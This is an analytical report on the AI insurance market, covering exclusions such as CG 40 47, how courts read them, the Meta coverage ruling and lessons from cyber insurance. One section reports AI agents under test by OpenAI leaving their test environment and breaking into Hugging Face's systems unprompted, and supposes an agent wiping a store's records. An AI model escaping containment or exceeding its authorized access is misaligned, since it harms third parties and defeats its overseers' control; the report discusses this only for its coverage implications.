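Leung and colleagues tried to chart the whole market as it stood in May 2026. They compared each of 55 threats, from hallucination to deepfake fraud, with 26 insurance items: 14 AI products or endorsements, six older types of policy and six exclusions. Three people independently coded every combination, using language models to help find sources, and settled disagreements by discussion.

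| Position | Combinations | Share of all 1,430 | Share of the 461 with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative cover | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| Not relevant, or no public position | 969 | 67.8% | – |

The 52.7 percent figure does not measure the share of AI risk that insurers cover. More than half of the 26 items are AI products, so a large affirmative count was likely from the start. The CGL policy is not among the six older types and appears in the map only through the exclusions that change it. Leung and colleagues also counted ISO's forms as excluding just three threats, though they say a broad reading could exclude many more.

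The coders relied on public materials, not the policies. If a product page named hallucination, they marked hallucination as affirmatively covered. Leung and colleagues therefore call their affirmative figures an upper bound. Broad phrases also produce marks in many categories at once, which helps explain why AIUC has 44 affirmative marks and Munich Re, with its narrower guarantee, only 12.

The results for individual threats are more useful. Nine products affirmatively cover intellectual property infringement and eight affirmatively cover hallucination, so a business worried about either has some choice of seller. No product affirmatively covers employees' use of AI tools without their employer's approval, known as "shadow AI". That could be an important gap for ordinary firms, where staff can easily open a free chatbot account. No product covers the combined losses that many insurers' customers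 would suffer if one widely used model failed, either.

A companion study by the same group, *Coverage Without Casualties?*, compared the threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, in which a system becomes less accurate as conditions change, but the study found no incidents of it. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat, but only three products covered it. Insurers may be selling cover for what they can measure rather than for what most often goes wrong.

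The incident data probably exaggerate the mismatch, because drift, a slow fall in accuracy, rarely makes the news. Munich Re's experience shows that drift causes insured losses, even if no public database records them.

### Newer policies for small businesses

Small firms had few options when the exclusions took effect, but insurers have since begun to design products for them. HSB, a Munich Re company, launched AI liability insurance for small and mid-sized businesses in March 2026, according to Leung and colleagues. In November, Cowbell announced a standalone policy for US businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf (Insurance Journal, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, 2026). The policy reportedly addresses losses that standard cyber and commercial general liability policies leave out (Rosanes, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for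 SMEs*, 2026).

Cowbell's announcement came just over ten months after ISO's exclusions took effect. Such a fast response is evidence for Abraham and Sharkey's view and against a 20-year wait for cover. But these policies may not replace the cover that the exclusions remove. A contractor whose policy includes the CG 40 47 exclusion needs cover for bodily injury and property damage, and a policy built around AI agents may not help if the contractor only used a chatbot to prepare an estimate.

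Some of the newest sellers are also very small. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, raised $10 million in October. It plans to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block bad decisions before they take effect and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Harbor would learn far more from constant monitoring than from an annual questionnaire. But if the $10 million were all it had to pay claims, four losses like the garden chain's would exhaust it. To insure many customers, a company of that size would need backing from larger insurers or reinsurers, the firms that have been most cautious about AI.

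### What buyers say they would pay

The main evidence of demand is still the Geneva Association's survey of 600 insurance buyers from China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. More than 90 percent wanted cover tailored to generative AI and, according to CSIS, more than two-thirds would pay at least 10 percent more for it.

The survey may overstate demand, because respondents did not have to choose between an actual policy and other uses of the money. But it also predates ISO's exclusions, so many firms could reasonably have thought that their existing policies covered AI. A buyer who has since received an exclusion might offer to pay more.

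Even if every respondent would really pay 10 percent more, that may not be enough. For example, a firm that pays $5,000 a year for general liability insurance would add $500 for AI cover. If the only possible AI claim were for $3 million, the insurer would break even, before expenses, only if the chance of a claim were 1 in 6,000 a year or lower. At the 1 in 150 chance assumed earlier for the garden chain's chatbot, the expected loss would be $20,000 a year, so the extra premium would have to be four times the price of the original policy.

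For a firm that uses AI only to draft letters, by contrast, $500 might be more than the cover is worth. The survey is therefore good evidence that companies want AI cover, but it can't show how many would buy it at a price insurers could sustain. Armilla, AIUC and their competitors could show this by publishing their sales, renewal and claims figures. Leung and colleagues found that none of the affirmative products had a published record of how its losses developed over time.

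## Whether broad exclusions settle coverage or cause more disputes

Insurers defend AI exclusions partly by arguing that they make policies clearer. When a policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer and policyholder may not learn what it covers until they dispute a claim. Lockton Re, quoted by CSIS, warned of a growing gap between what general liability insurers intend to cover and what their wording covers. An exclusion narrows that gap, and in simple cases, such as a defamatory advertisement written by a chatbot, the result is clear. Lyons calls the exclusions a rational response to real uncertainty but thinks they could cause a new generation of disputes over what they exclude.

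Policies without an exclusion are not always clear either. Chubb, which has filed for AI exclusions, tells risk managers to assume that AI could make some of their cover ambiguous. Its checklist includes two questions that an exclusion on a general liability policy does not settle: whether an AI error falls within the definition of "professional services", and whether AI-generated output can be an "instruction" under a crime policy.

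### Marsh's objection

Marsh, a large insurance broker, is the best-known critic of broad exclusions. Its chief executive, John Doyle, told an earnings call in October that such exclusions could bring "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, said that some AI risks develop from risks insurers already cover, and that it will be "impossible to unbundle" AI from the chain of causes behind those losses. He said other AI risks expose gaps in existing products, which insurers could adapt. He was not certain that any risk is unique to AI, though he was open to the possibility.

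Suppose AI software schedules a warehouse's shifts and leaves one short of staff, and a tired worker drops a pallet on a visitor. The schedule, the staffing and the worker's carelessness all contributed to the injury. The insurer has covered accidents like this for decades, but if the policy has a broad AI exclusion, somebody has to decide whether the injury counts as an AI loss.

Marsh has commercial reasons both to oppose exclusions and to welcome them. As a broker, it acts for insurance buyers and earns commissions or fees for placing cover. It would have to explain lost cover to unhappy clients, but exclusions also create demand for separate AI policies that it could sell. Doyle also said there had been very few claims so far, so Marsh's forecast and the insurers' promise of clarity both rest on reasoning about how future claims will go.

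Marsh's argument also conflates lost cover with uncertainty. An exclusion for any loss in which software played any part would be easy to apply, but it would remove most of the policy. Buyers would object to losing cover, even though they would know exactly what was covered. Disputes are more likely when an exclusion is broad enough to reach ordinary accidents but still requires someone to prove a link to AI.

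### How courts read an exclusion

The general rules in insurance disputes favor the customer. The customer has to show that a loss falls within the policy's coverage, but the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. If an exclusion has two reasonable readings, courts generally choose the one that favors the customer, because the insurer wrote it and could have made it clearer. Some courts relax this rule for large companies that negotiated their own wording.

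The rule should help customers in disputes over the unclear word "responses" in ISO's definition. If a manufacturer argued that a vision system's "pass" is not a response, it would only need to show that its reading was reasonable, even if the insurer's was too.

It helps less with "arising out of", because many US courts consider the phrase broad but not ambiguous. In *Mount Vernon Fire Insurance v. Creative Housing* (1996), a woman attacked in an apartment building sued the owner for negligence. The owner's policy excluded claims "based on" assault, which New York's highest court treated as equivalent to "arising out of". The court applied the exclusion because there would have been no claim without the assault. In *Taurus Holdings v. United States Fidelity and Guaranty* (2005), Florida's Supreme Court read "arising out of" to require a link stronger than coincidence but weaker than proximate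 cause, which a plaintiff must usually prove to win damages.

These tests would resolve some of the cases that worry contractors. If a builder's AI tool miscalculated the load on a beam and the beam fell on someone, the injury would arise out of AI in either state. If the tool had only added up the labor costs for the same job, its use would be coincidental to the injury.

Lawyers for policyholders argue for a narrower reading. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* says that courts have refused to let such phrases automatically bar every claim with a remote connection to the excluded conduct. It adds that courts have found cover where the injury could have happened without that conduct. The article cites no cases for this, but it is consistent with the New York test, under which an exclusion should not apply to an injury that would have happened anyway.

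Losses with several causes are harder to decide. In *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973), a man had filed the trigger mechanism of his pistol so that it fired too easily. He drove off the road while hunting, the car hit a bump, and the gun went off and injured a passenger. His homeowner's policy excluded injuries arising out of the use of a vehicle. The California Supreme Court held that the policy covered the injury because filing the trigger was a careless act that did not depend on the driving. A court using the *Creative Housing* test might well have decided the other way, since the gun would not have gone off without the bump.

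A policyholder can also argue that an exclusion makes its cover illusory by taking back practically everything the policy promised. Policyholder Pulse predicts that this argument will matter more as AI spreads through marketing, logistics and hiring, because almost any claim could then have some connection to AI. The argument looks weak today for an ordinary retailer with CG 40 47, since the policy would still pay if a shopper slipped on a wet floor. An AI software firm whose E&O policy contains Berkley's clause has a much better case, because it bought cover for mistakes in its service and nearly all of them would involve AI.

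McMullin knew of no bellwether case on the AI exclusions in July 2026, and in December Lyons still described the disputes as yet to come. For now, lawyers have to predict the outcome from rulings about assaults, guns and cars.

### One injury under four wordings

Suppose a customer loses the assembly instructions for a loft bed and asks the furniture store's chatbot how to put it together. The chatbot's answer leaves out two brackets. The bed collapses, and the customer breaks a hip and sues the store. The jury awards the customer $400,000, and the store's lawyers cost $100,000. The store has a CGL policy with a $1 million limit and, for simplicity, no deductible.

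If the policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer should pay the full $500,000, because Coverage A covers bodily injury. With CG 40 47 attached, the store would probably have to pay all of it. The customer would have used the brackets if the chatbot had mentioned them, so the injury arose out of generative AI even under a fairly strict test. With CG 40 48 attached instead, the insurer would pay the $500,000, because that form changes only Coverage B.

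Berkley's clause would not affect this claim, because Berkley did not write it for CGL policies. The store might have the clause on its E&O policy, but E&O policies usually exclude bodily injury anyway. The table compares the wordings as if an insurer had copied Berkley's clause into the store's CGL policy, and it includes different versions of the customer's complaint.

| CGL wording | Complaint blames only the chatbot | Complaint also blames a cracked bolt | Complaint blames the chatbot, but an employee wrote the instructions |
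|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Insurer defends and pays | Insurer defends and pays | Insurer defends and pays |
| CG 40 47 | Probably no defense or payment | Probably a defense; payment depends on the cause and the state | Defense in doubt at first; insurer should pay the damages |
| CG 40 48 | Insurer defends and pays | Insurer defends and pays | Insurer defends and pays |
| Berkley's clause, if copied into the policy | No defense or payment | Probably a defense; payment depends on the cause and the state | Possibly no defense or payment, although nobody used AI |

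If the cracked bolt would have brought the bed down by itself, the store has a good case for cover in any state, despite CG 40 47. The exclusion would cause trouble if it took both the cracked bolt and the missing brackets to bring the bed down, because the outcome could then depend on the state, with $400,000 at stake. A California court following *Partridge* could make the insurer pay, since the bad bolt had nothing to do with AI. A New York court could find that there would have been no injury without the chatbot and let the insurer refuse to pay.

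Without the exclusion, the store and its insurer would have no reason to separate the two causes, because both would fall under Coverage A. This is good support for Studer's point about unbundling, at least for injuries that AI only partly caused. When the chatbot is the only cause, CG 40 47 fairly clearly excludes the claim. Whether the exclusion settles more disputes than it causes therefore depends on the share of claims that involve AI alone, which will probably fall as businesses build AI into more of their ordinary work.

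### When a complaint merely mentions AI

Allen warned in the CSIS paper that even a weak allegation of AI use could trigger Berkley's clause. The closest example in the table is the complaint that wrongly blames the chatbot.

But the clause, as quoted by Policyholder Pulse, also requires the claim to be "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the alleged use, so AI must be part of what the plaintiff says caused the harm. If the injured customer's complaint mentioned that the store also used AI to screen job applicants, the claim about the bed would not arise out of that use.

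The rules on the duty to defend give the store more protection. The Delaware Superior Court's *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC* (2026) sets out California's rules. The policyholder needs to show only that a claim may fall within the policy, while the insurer has to prove that it cannot. Courts look at the facts the plaintiff alleges, rather than the labels the complaint gives them, and at known facts from outside the complaint. According to Policyholder Pulse, an insurer generally has to defend a whole lawsuit if the policy potentially covers any part of it. One vague sentence about AI in a complaint about a cracked bolt should therefore rarely end the insurer's duty to defend.

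Even so, an insurer that agrees to defend a claim can keep the dispute over cover open. It can pay the lawyers under a "reservation of rights", without conceding that the policy covers the claim. In California, it can later ask for the money back if a court finds that it never had a duty to defend. A small firm that accepts a defence on these terms may not know for years whether it will have to repay the insurer.

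Plaintiffs also have a reason to leave AI out of their complaints. An injured customer usually wants the store's insurance to cover the claim, so a lawyer who knows about the exclusion may allege only "wrong instructions". The insurer might then have to pay for the defense and raise the exclusion later, when damages are due. Here the classification risk that Fenwick describes helps the store. A business rival that wanted to exhaust the store's funds would instead have a reason to mention AI.

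Allen's warning is more accurate for D&O insurance. Berkley's clause also excludes claims over statements about AI. If shareholders sue executives for exaggerating what the company's AI can do, the whole complaint is about AI, and the insurer could refuse to pay for the defense even if the accusation is false. A complaint that mentions AI only in passing should not lose cover.

### The ruling on Meta's insurers

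Customers can also lose cover for harm from automated systems even if their policy has no AI exclusion. On 27 February 2026 the Delaware Superior Court ruled that Hartford, Chubb and other insurers had no duty to defend Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in lawsuits over harm to children. The lawsuits include about 3,400 complaints on behalf of individual children, about 1,700 from school districts and local governments, and claims by 43 states. The plaintiffs say Meta designed its platforms to be addictive, partly by using algorithms to choose what children saw.

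The policies covered bodily injury from an "occurrence", which both sides agreed meant an accident. Applying California law, the court found that the complaints alleged only deliberate conduct, because Meta had chosen its features to increase engagement. It did not matter to the court whether Meta meant to hurt anyone, or that many plaintiffs called its conduct negligent.

The court then asked whether some unexpected and independent event had caused the harm. Meta pointed to harmful posts by its users. The court answered that, according to the complaints, Meta had designed the platforms to deliver such posts, so their effect on children was not a matter of chance.

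The ruling was therefore about deliberate conduct, not whether a policy that doesn't mention AI covers AI losses. The court decided only who had to pay for Meta's defense and did not rule on the insurers' other arguments. Salimbene and Fliegel (2026), in *Insurance Coverage Fallout in the Wake of Social Media Addiction Ruling*, write that more than 20 insurers could avoid those costs if higher courts uphold the ruling.

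Lawyers for policyholders worry about how far the reasoning could spread. William Um, quoted in an article that Perkins Coie posted, said that many coverage decisions involve a company that acted deliberately without intending harm, and that the Delaware approach would undo a number of them. Law360's *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend* makes a similar argument.

Their concern applies to the furniture store too. Its insurer could argue that the injury was no accident because the store deliberately put a chatbot on its website. The store could reply, with good reason, that the court contrasted Meta's design choices with real slips, such as a misprint in an advertisement or a worker dropping a chainsaw. When a chatbot leaves out two brackets, the error looks more like a misprint, since nobody at the store chose the wrong instructions.

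The reply would be weaker if the store knew the chatbot was unreliable. The court relied partly on an earlier case in which a builder installed carpet tiles despite knowing about a moisture problem, and treated the later damage as a known risk. A store whose own tests had found one wrong answer in fifty could face the same argument. The court also repeated a California rule that negligent misrepresentations are not accidents, which an insurer might try to apply to wrong instructions. So in California, the entry "Insurer defends and pays" for a policy without an exclusion is likely but not certain.

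### The Hugging Face intrusion

Insurers drafted most technology E&O and general liability policies on the assumption that a person makes the decisions. Ropes & Gray warns that it may be unclear whether these policies cover losses that an AI system causes by acting on its own. The same question arose for cyber insurance in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company, without any person telling them to.

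Rosanes, in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*, argues that Hugging Face's own cyber policy might not cover such an event. He writes that most policies require an unauthorized human actor, or malicious code that a human attacker deployed. He quotes no policy to support this, and Hugging Face had not disclosed any claim. A victim could claim much more easily under a policy that covers "unauthorized access" without requiring a human attacker.

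The answer also depends on who legally committed the intrusion. James Li, writing for the Casualty Actuarial Society, says that AI agents are not legal persons anywhere and that the law attributes their actions to their owners. On that view, the intruder at Hugging Face was OpenAI, an outside company without permission to enter. The intrusion should then satisfy a policy that requires access by an unauthorized party, but might not satisfy one that requires a person with malicious intent, since nobody at OpenAI ordered it.

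A business whose own agent causes the damage has a harder problem. Suppose the furniture store gives an agent a login to its stock system, and the agent wipes the records. Nobody broke in, and if the policy covers mistakes by an "employee" or an "authorized user" but defines these as people, the agent is neither. The store could reply that the agent is a tool, so the mistake was the store's own, just as it would be if an employee had run a faulty program. If the policy didn't define the words, the rule on ambiguity would help the store.

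Counting AI agents as employees would not always help customers, because policies often exclude some deliberate wrongdoing by the customer's own people. If an agent broke into another company's systems, the insurer might treat it as a dishonest employee and refuse to pay. A definition written for agents would avoid this problem, but it would have to specify whether their unauthorized acts count as the customer's errors or as deliberate conduct.

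In a California case that the Delaware court discussed, an employer had negligently hired a man who later assaulted a child. The California Supreme Court held that the assault could be an accident from the employer's point of view because the employer had not foreseen it. A company could make the same argument under a CGL policy if its AI agent physically injured someone by doing something dangerous without instructions. The insurer would answer that, after the events of July 2026, companies should foresee that agents sometimes exceed their instructions.

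## Whether AI will follow the path of cyber insurance

Optimists and pessimists about AI insurance both cite cyber insurance. Abraham and Sharkey point out that cyber insurance also started with a little explicit cover and is now a thriving business. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, who teaches cybersecurity policy at Tufts, argue that cyber insurers learned to pay for computer attacks without doing much to prevent them. Both sides can be right, because insurance can sell well without making its buyers safer.

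Cyber insurance is also the model most of the industry has in mind for AI. CSIS quotes Gretchen Hoff Varner, a lawyer who has advised insurers on AI exclusions. She said insurers had excluded cyber losses, created a new type of product for them, and were now applying the "same playbook" to AI.

### From data breaches to a separate policy

Insurers sold the first significant cyber policies in the late 1990s, with narrow cover and very low limits. Demand grew after California passed the first US data breach notification law in 2002. The law required companies to tell people when a breach exposed their personal information, and those people could then sue. Insurers began to cover the legal costs. In a 2015 study that Schwarcz and Wolff cite, breached firms spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on notifying people.

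During the 2000s and 2010s, ISO wrote endorsements that removed electronic data and other digital losses from the CGL policy. The first cyber policies came before most of these exclusions, according to dates given by CSIS, although CSIS itself describes the exclusions as coming first and the separate product afterwards. The exclusions gave businesses a stronger reason to buy cyber policies, which already existed. AI insurance has developed in a similar order. Munich Re began selling its performance cover in 2018, more than seven years before ISO's AI exclusions took effect.

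Between 2013 and 2017, large breaches at Target, Sony Pictures, Anthem and Equifax gave insurers claims they could use to estimate prices. Policy limits also rose. According to Verisk, the big losses of 2013 and 2014 fell under policies with limits of around $100 million, but by 2017 some companies had at least $500 million of cover.

### NotPetya and the Merck dispute

Many companies had little or no cyber insurance, and their property and liability policies often didn't say whether they covered cyberattacks. The industry calls this ambiguity "silent cyber". Insurers had some warning of the danger. Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Has Potentially Large Exposure to Catastrophic Cyber Attack* (2016) reported that at least 40 percent of 392 reinsurance policies reviewed at Lloyd's had no standard cyber exclusion.

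In June 2017, attackers broke into a Ukrainian company that made accounting software and hid the NotPetya malware in its updates. According to the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc., et al. vs. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), the malware reached about 10,000 computers at the drug company Merck within 90 seconds, and more than 40,000 in the end. It spread to at least 64 countries. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the attack to the Russian government and puts total losses at an estimated $10 billion.

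Artemis' *Merck & silent cyber impacts drove Petya industry loss* reports that PCS, Verisk's catastrophe data unit, estimated insurers' share of the Petya losses at about $3.3 billion. PCS classed about 90 percent of that as silent cyber. Merck accounted for roughly $2 billion, of which only $250 million came from its cyber policy.

Most of Merck's property insurers refused to pay. Their policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government, and their consultant had concluded that people working for Russia were very likely behind the attack. Merck sued over claims of about $1.4 billion. A trial court ruled for Merck in 2021, noting that insurers knew cyberattacks were becoming more common but had not changed the exclusion. The appeal court agreed in May 2023. By then many insurers had settled, and the remaining eight were disputing about $699 million. They settled in January 2024,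 just before the state's highest court was due to hear the case. The parties did not disclose the terms, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The Merck case gives insurers a good reason to write AI exclusions before large claims arrive, since old wording may not protect them from a new kind of loss. It is a less clear example of silent cover, because Merck's property policies expressly defined physical damage to include the corruption of computer data and covered shutdowns caused by malicious attacks on its computers. PCS apparently counted the loss as silent because the policies were not sold as cyber insurance. If Merck's $1.75 billion property loss were counted as explicit cover instead, the silent share of NotPetya's insured losses would fall from 90 percent to under 40 percent. The $1.75 billion figure is itself uncertain, because it equals the full limit of Merck's property insurance and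 exceeds what Merck reportedly claimed. Estimates of silent AI exposure could depend just as heavily on how policies are classified.

### What the Lloyd's order did to cover

On 4 July 2019, Lloyd's ordered its underwriters to end uncertainty about cyber cover by either excluding cyber losses or expressly covering them in every policy (Dunn, 2019, *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures*). The rule applied to property policies from 1 January 2020 and to liability policies and reinsurance in stages over the next two years. It defined cyber losses to include accidents as well as attacks.

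Most insurers chose to exclude cyber losses, although they were free to cover them, according to Marsh's *Silent Cyber* (2020), a guide for the broker's customers. They worried that a single event could cause losses for many customers. Marsh also complained that the new wordings were inconsistent and sometimes too broad. Some excluded damage that property policies had always covered, just because technology played some part in causing it. In October 2026, Marsh's executives made almost the same complaint about AI exclusions.

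One of Marsh's examples is malware that scrambles a factory's control system and starts a fire. A property policy that did not mention cyber risks could have paid to rebuild the factory, but one with a broad cyber exclusion would not. The factory's separate cyber policy might pay for data recovery and lost business, but such policies offered little cover for physical damage. Marsh said that extra policies to fill the gap tended to be expensive and might not replace all the cover the exclusion removed. *London Market Cyber Exclusions*, by the broker BMS, also described a new gap in property cover.

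Both brokers work for insurance buyers, and neither counted the policies or claims affected. Marsh also wrote only six months after the order took effect. But the gap they describe is relevant to AI because CG 40 47 removes cover for injury and physical damage too. The cyber market did best at replacing cover for financial losses, so its success is weaker evidence that specialist AI insurers will cover what that form excludes.

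The order applied only to Lloyd's, and silent cyber exposure continued elsewhere. Claims Journal's *Property Insurers Exposed to $12.5B in ‘Silent Cyber’ Losses, Market Analysts Say* (2021) reported that US property insurers still faced a modeled $12.5 billion in unpriced cyber losses in a once-in-a-century bad year.

The Lloyd's Market Association had not drafted AI exclusions by June 2026. Its head of technical underwriting, David Powell, said it was waiting for the market to ask for them. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (2026) also reports that US insurers were not often using the exclusions they had filed. Liability insurance prices were falling, which made insurers reluctant to offer less cover. Without an order like the 2019 one on cyber cover, silent AI cover could last for years.

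### The market that formed

US premiums for cyber insurance grew quickly after 2019. The table uses figures for US-based insurers from the NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025). The last column shows premiums divided by the number of policies.

| Year | Premiums | Policies in force | Average premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.25 billion | 3.31 million | $680 |
| 2020 | $2.77 billion | 4.02 million | $690 |
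| 2021 | $4.80 billion | 3.75 million | $1,280 |
| 2022 | $7.24 billion | 3.91 million | $1,850 |
| 2023 | $7.25 billion | 4.37 million | $1,660 |
| 2024 | $7.08 billion | 4.37 million | $1,620 |

Most of the growth came from higher prices. Premiums more than tripled between 2019 and 2022, while the number of policies rose by only 18 percent, despite a fall in 2021. Insurers were reacting to a surge in ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment. It would therefore be wrong to credit the growth to cyber exclusions pushing customers into separate policies, although Leonard (2020), in *Lloyd’s Burns Off Cyber Fog*, reported that cyber insurers expected the exclusions to bring them much new business.

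US cyber insurance premiums, including those of foreign insurers, totaled $9.14 billion in 2024, down 7 percent from 2023. Abraham and Sharkey call cyber insurance a $16.6 billion business "in the U.S. alone", but that looks like a worldwide figure. The NAIC puts global premiums at nearly $15 billion in 2024, and Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026) puts them above $16 billion in 2025.

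Their main point still holds despite the mistake. Cyber insurance is a large and profitable market. In 2025 its US claims cost 53 cents of each premium dollar, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026). That was the highest level since the ransomware surge, yet insurers were still competing for customers. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that prices had fallen for eight quarters in a row by early 2026. But the market is still much smaller than many expected. Harrington (2026), in *Cyber Insurance*, writes that premiums are likely to fall far short of the "giddy projections" of the 2000s and 2010s.

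Cyber insurance is only partly separate from other insurance. In 2024, 55 percent of US cyber policies were endorsements to other policies, though these brought in only 4 percent of cyber premiums. If AI cover develops the same way, many small firms may get a modest amount of it through a policy they already buy, while larger firms buy separate policies with higher limits.

### Whether insurers made their customers safer

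In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. The government hoped that insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and charge less to companies that took them, as they had done with fire safety. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance*, a paper from 2006, had already described lower premiums as one of the main incentives for better security.

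Schwarcz and Wolff find that this mostly did not happen. Insurers relied on long questionnaires, from which they could learn that a company used multi-factor authentication (a second check, such as a code sent to a phone, when someone logs in) but not that it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Because insurers could not measure security well, most based their prices on a company's revenue and industry. A company that spent more on security therefore had little reason to expect a lower premium.

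Insurers also learned less from claims than the government had hoped. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that the lawyers insurers supplied after an attack sometimes did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, because plaintiffs might use the records in court. Attackers also kept changing their methods. Insurers did not expect the jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums.

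Gregory Allen accepts this account in his CSIS paper but says it strengthens his case. In his view, cyber insurers failed to improve security because they had no way to verify what customers did, no shared data on incidents and no agreed standards to audit against. He wants governments to help build all three for AI from the start. Schwarcz and Wolff partly agree, since they also want regulators to require incident reports. The US Congress did not pass a law requiring such reports for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure until 2022, twenty years after California's breach law.

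But Allen's reply addresses only part of the problem. Schwarcz and Wolff say insurers tried working with technology firms to assess customers, but many still used questionnaires because brokers and clients disliked anything more intrusive. A better audit would not help much if an insurer that required it lost business to one that didn't. Verification would have to be cheap, or every insurer would have to require it.

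Allen's paper is also inconsistent about cyber insurance. It first says that underwriters' requirements determined how companies practiced cybersecurity, but later accepts that those requirements were shallow and that insurers enforced them unevenly. The later description fits the evidence better.

There is some evidence that insurers helped improve cybersecurity. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits them with making multi-factor authentication standard, though it is a commentary and does not test the claim. The NAIC reports that average ransom payments by US clients of the broker Aon fell 77 percent in 2024, and attributes the drop to better controls and negotiation. But the number of cyber claims at US insurers rose almost 40 percent that year. Customers may have become better at recovering from attacks but not at preventing them.

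The Institute for Law & AI also published a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, which finds considerable room for insurers to reduce harm. It draws on research about insurance in general, so it is better evidence of what insurers can do than of how cyber insurers have acted. None of these sources compares companies that had to meet an insurer's security requirements with similar companies that did not, which would be a stronger test.

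Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers could build reliable models of crashes by self-driving cars, because these crashes are hard to hide and may be frequent enough to study. They are more pessimistic about chatbots and AI agents, whose mistakes often stay private.

### How quickly AI cover could grow

Cyber insurance took twenty years to develop, but much of that time passed before large breaches gave companies a strong reason to buy it. Allen overlooks this in objecting that businesses adopting AI cannot wait twenty years for cover. AI lawsuits are already increasing, and insurers and brokers have experience of building a market for a new technology.

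CSIS writes that cyber policies matured only when insurers had enough data to price them, but the ransomware surge suggests otherwise. Insurers had been selling cyber cover for two decades and still badly misjudged their losses, yet they raised prices and stayed in business. A lack of good data may therefore make AI cover expensive and unstable without stopping insurers from selling it.

Forecasts for separate AI insurance are modest so far. Bill Pieroni of the technology company DXC told Insurance Insider that it could bring in $1 billion a year in premiums by 2029, about a sixteenth of what cyber insurance brings in now. That would be fast growth for such a new product, but it would leave most AI losses to ordinary policies.

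Trout and colleagues think it is healthy for insurers to exclude AI losses they never priced, but warn that exclusions could also delay AI cover because they give insurers no clear way back into the market. An insurer that excludes AI losses receives no AI claims to learn from. In cyber, specialists gathered that experience while other insurers were excluding the risk, so AI insurance will probably depend on specialists too.

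### AI as a part of many losses

A data breach or ransomware attack is a distinct event, with a date and usually an intruder, while AI is often hard to separate from the rest of what a business does. Pieroni said that insurers could "wall that off" with cyber but that silent AI would be a much deeper problem. If he is right, AI losses will be harder than cyber losses to move out of ordinary policies and into a separate one.

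Cyber losses were not easy to separate from other losses either. Marsh's 2020 guide describes a hacked heating system that explodes in a store, which would involve a general liability policy, and a data breach that leads to a shareholder lawsuit, which would involve a D&O policy. But AI losses are harder to separate, because an insurer can usually tell whether someone broke into a network but may never find out whether a bad hiring decision came from a manager or from the software the manager used.

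AI insurers also can't reuse much of what cyber insurers know about prevention. Erin Kenneally studied 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. Hinton reports that in 329 of them, no standard cyber precaution would have helped. Multi-factor authentication, for example, does not stop a chatbot from giving wrong instructions. Kenneally has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but one would expect it, since most AI failures involve no intruder.

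Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers may learn more slowly about AI because its losses fall under so many types of policy. A cyber underwriter sees hundreds of breaches, but underwriters who handle employment, professional and general liability claims might each see only a few AI losses, and might not recognize them as such.

### One supplier, many customers

Allen also argues that an AI failure could spread further than a cyber failure. He writes that the computer systems of individual organizations limit cyber losses, because a breach at one company does not automatically reach every other company with the same software. A defect in a widely used AI model could cause losses for thousands of businesses at once.

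That is true of many breaches but not of cyber losses in general. NotPetya reached hundreds of organizations after its creators compromised one small software supplier. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world without any attack. Elsewhere in his paper, Allen cites the CrowdStrike outage as an example of the pattern he fears from AI.

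Both failures spread widely, but neither produced large insurance claims from thousands of companies, so cyber insurers have not yet had to pay for the worst case. According to Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?*, two policyholders accounted for more than 80 percent of NotPetya's insured losses. Insurance Business' *The US$50 billion claim keeping insurers awake* puts the insured cost of the CrowdStrike outage at several hundred million dollars or more, and still treats NotPetya as the benchmark for a cyber catastrophe.

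An AI failure could be harder to contain than the CrowdStrike outage. Crashed computers are obvious within minutes, while a model that gives slightly wrong medical advice might go unnoticed for months. But businesses use the same model for different tasks and check its output in different ways, so one defect would not necessarily harm them all. Insurance Insider's sources expected silent AI losses to build gradually rather than come from a single event like NotPetya.

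A cyber insurance market formed despite the risk of shared failures, but that risk limited what insurers would sell. Many excluded attacks by governments and attacks on critical infrastructure, and capped the total amount of cover they offered. They also passed much of the risk to reinsurers. The NAIC reports that reinsurers received 50 to 65 percent of global cyber premiums in 2022, and that five of them hold about 62 percent of that business. AI insurers would probably need reinsurance too, and a few reinsurers could then decide how much AI cover insurers can sell.

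## Losses that strike many policyholders at once, and the proposed federal backstop

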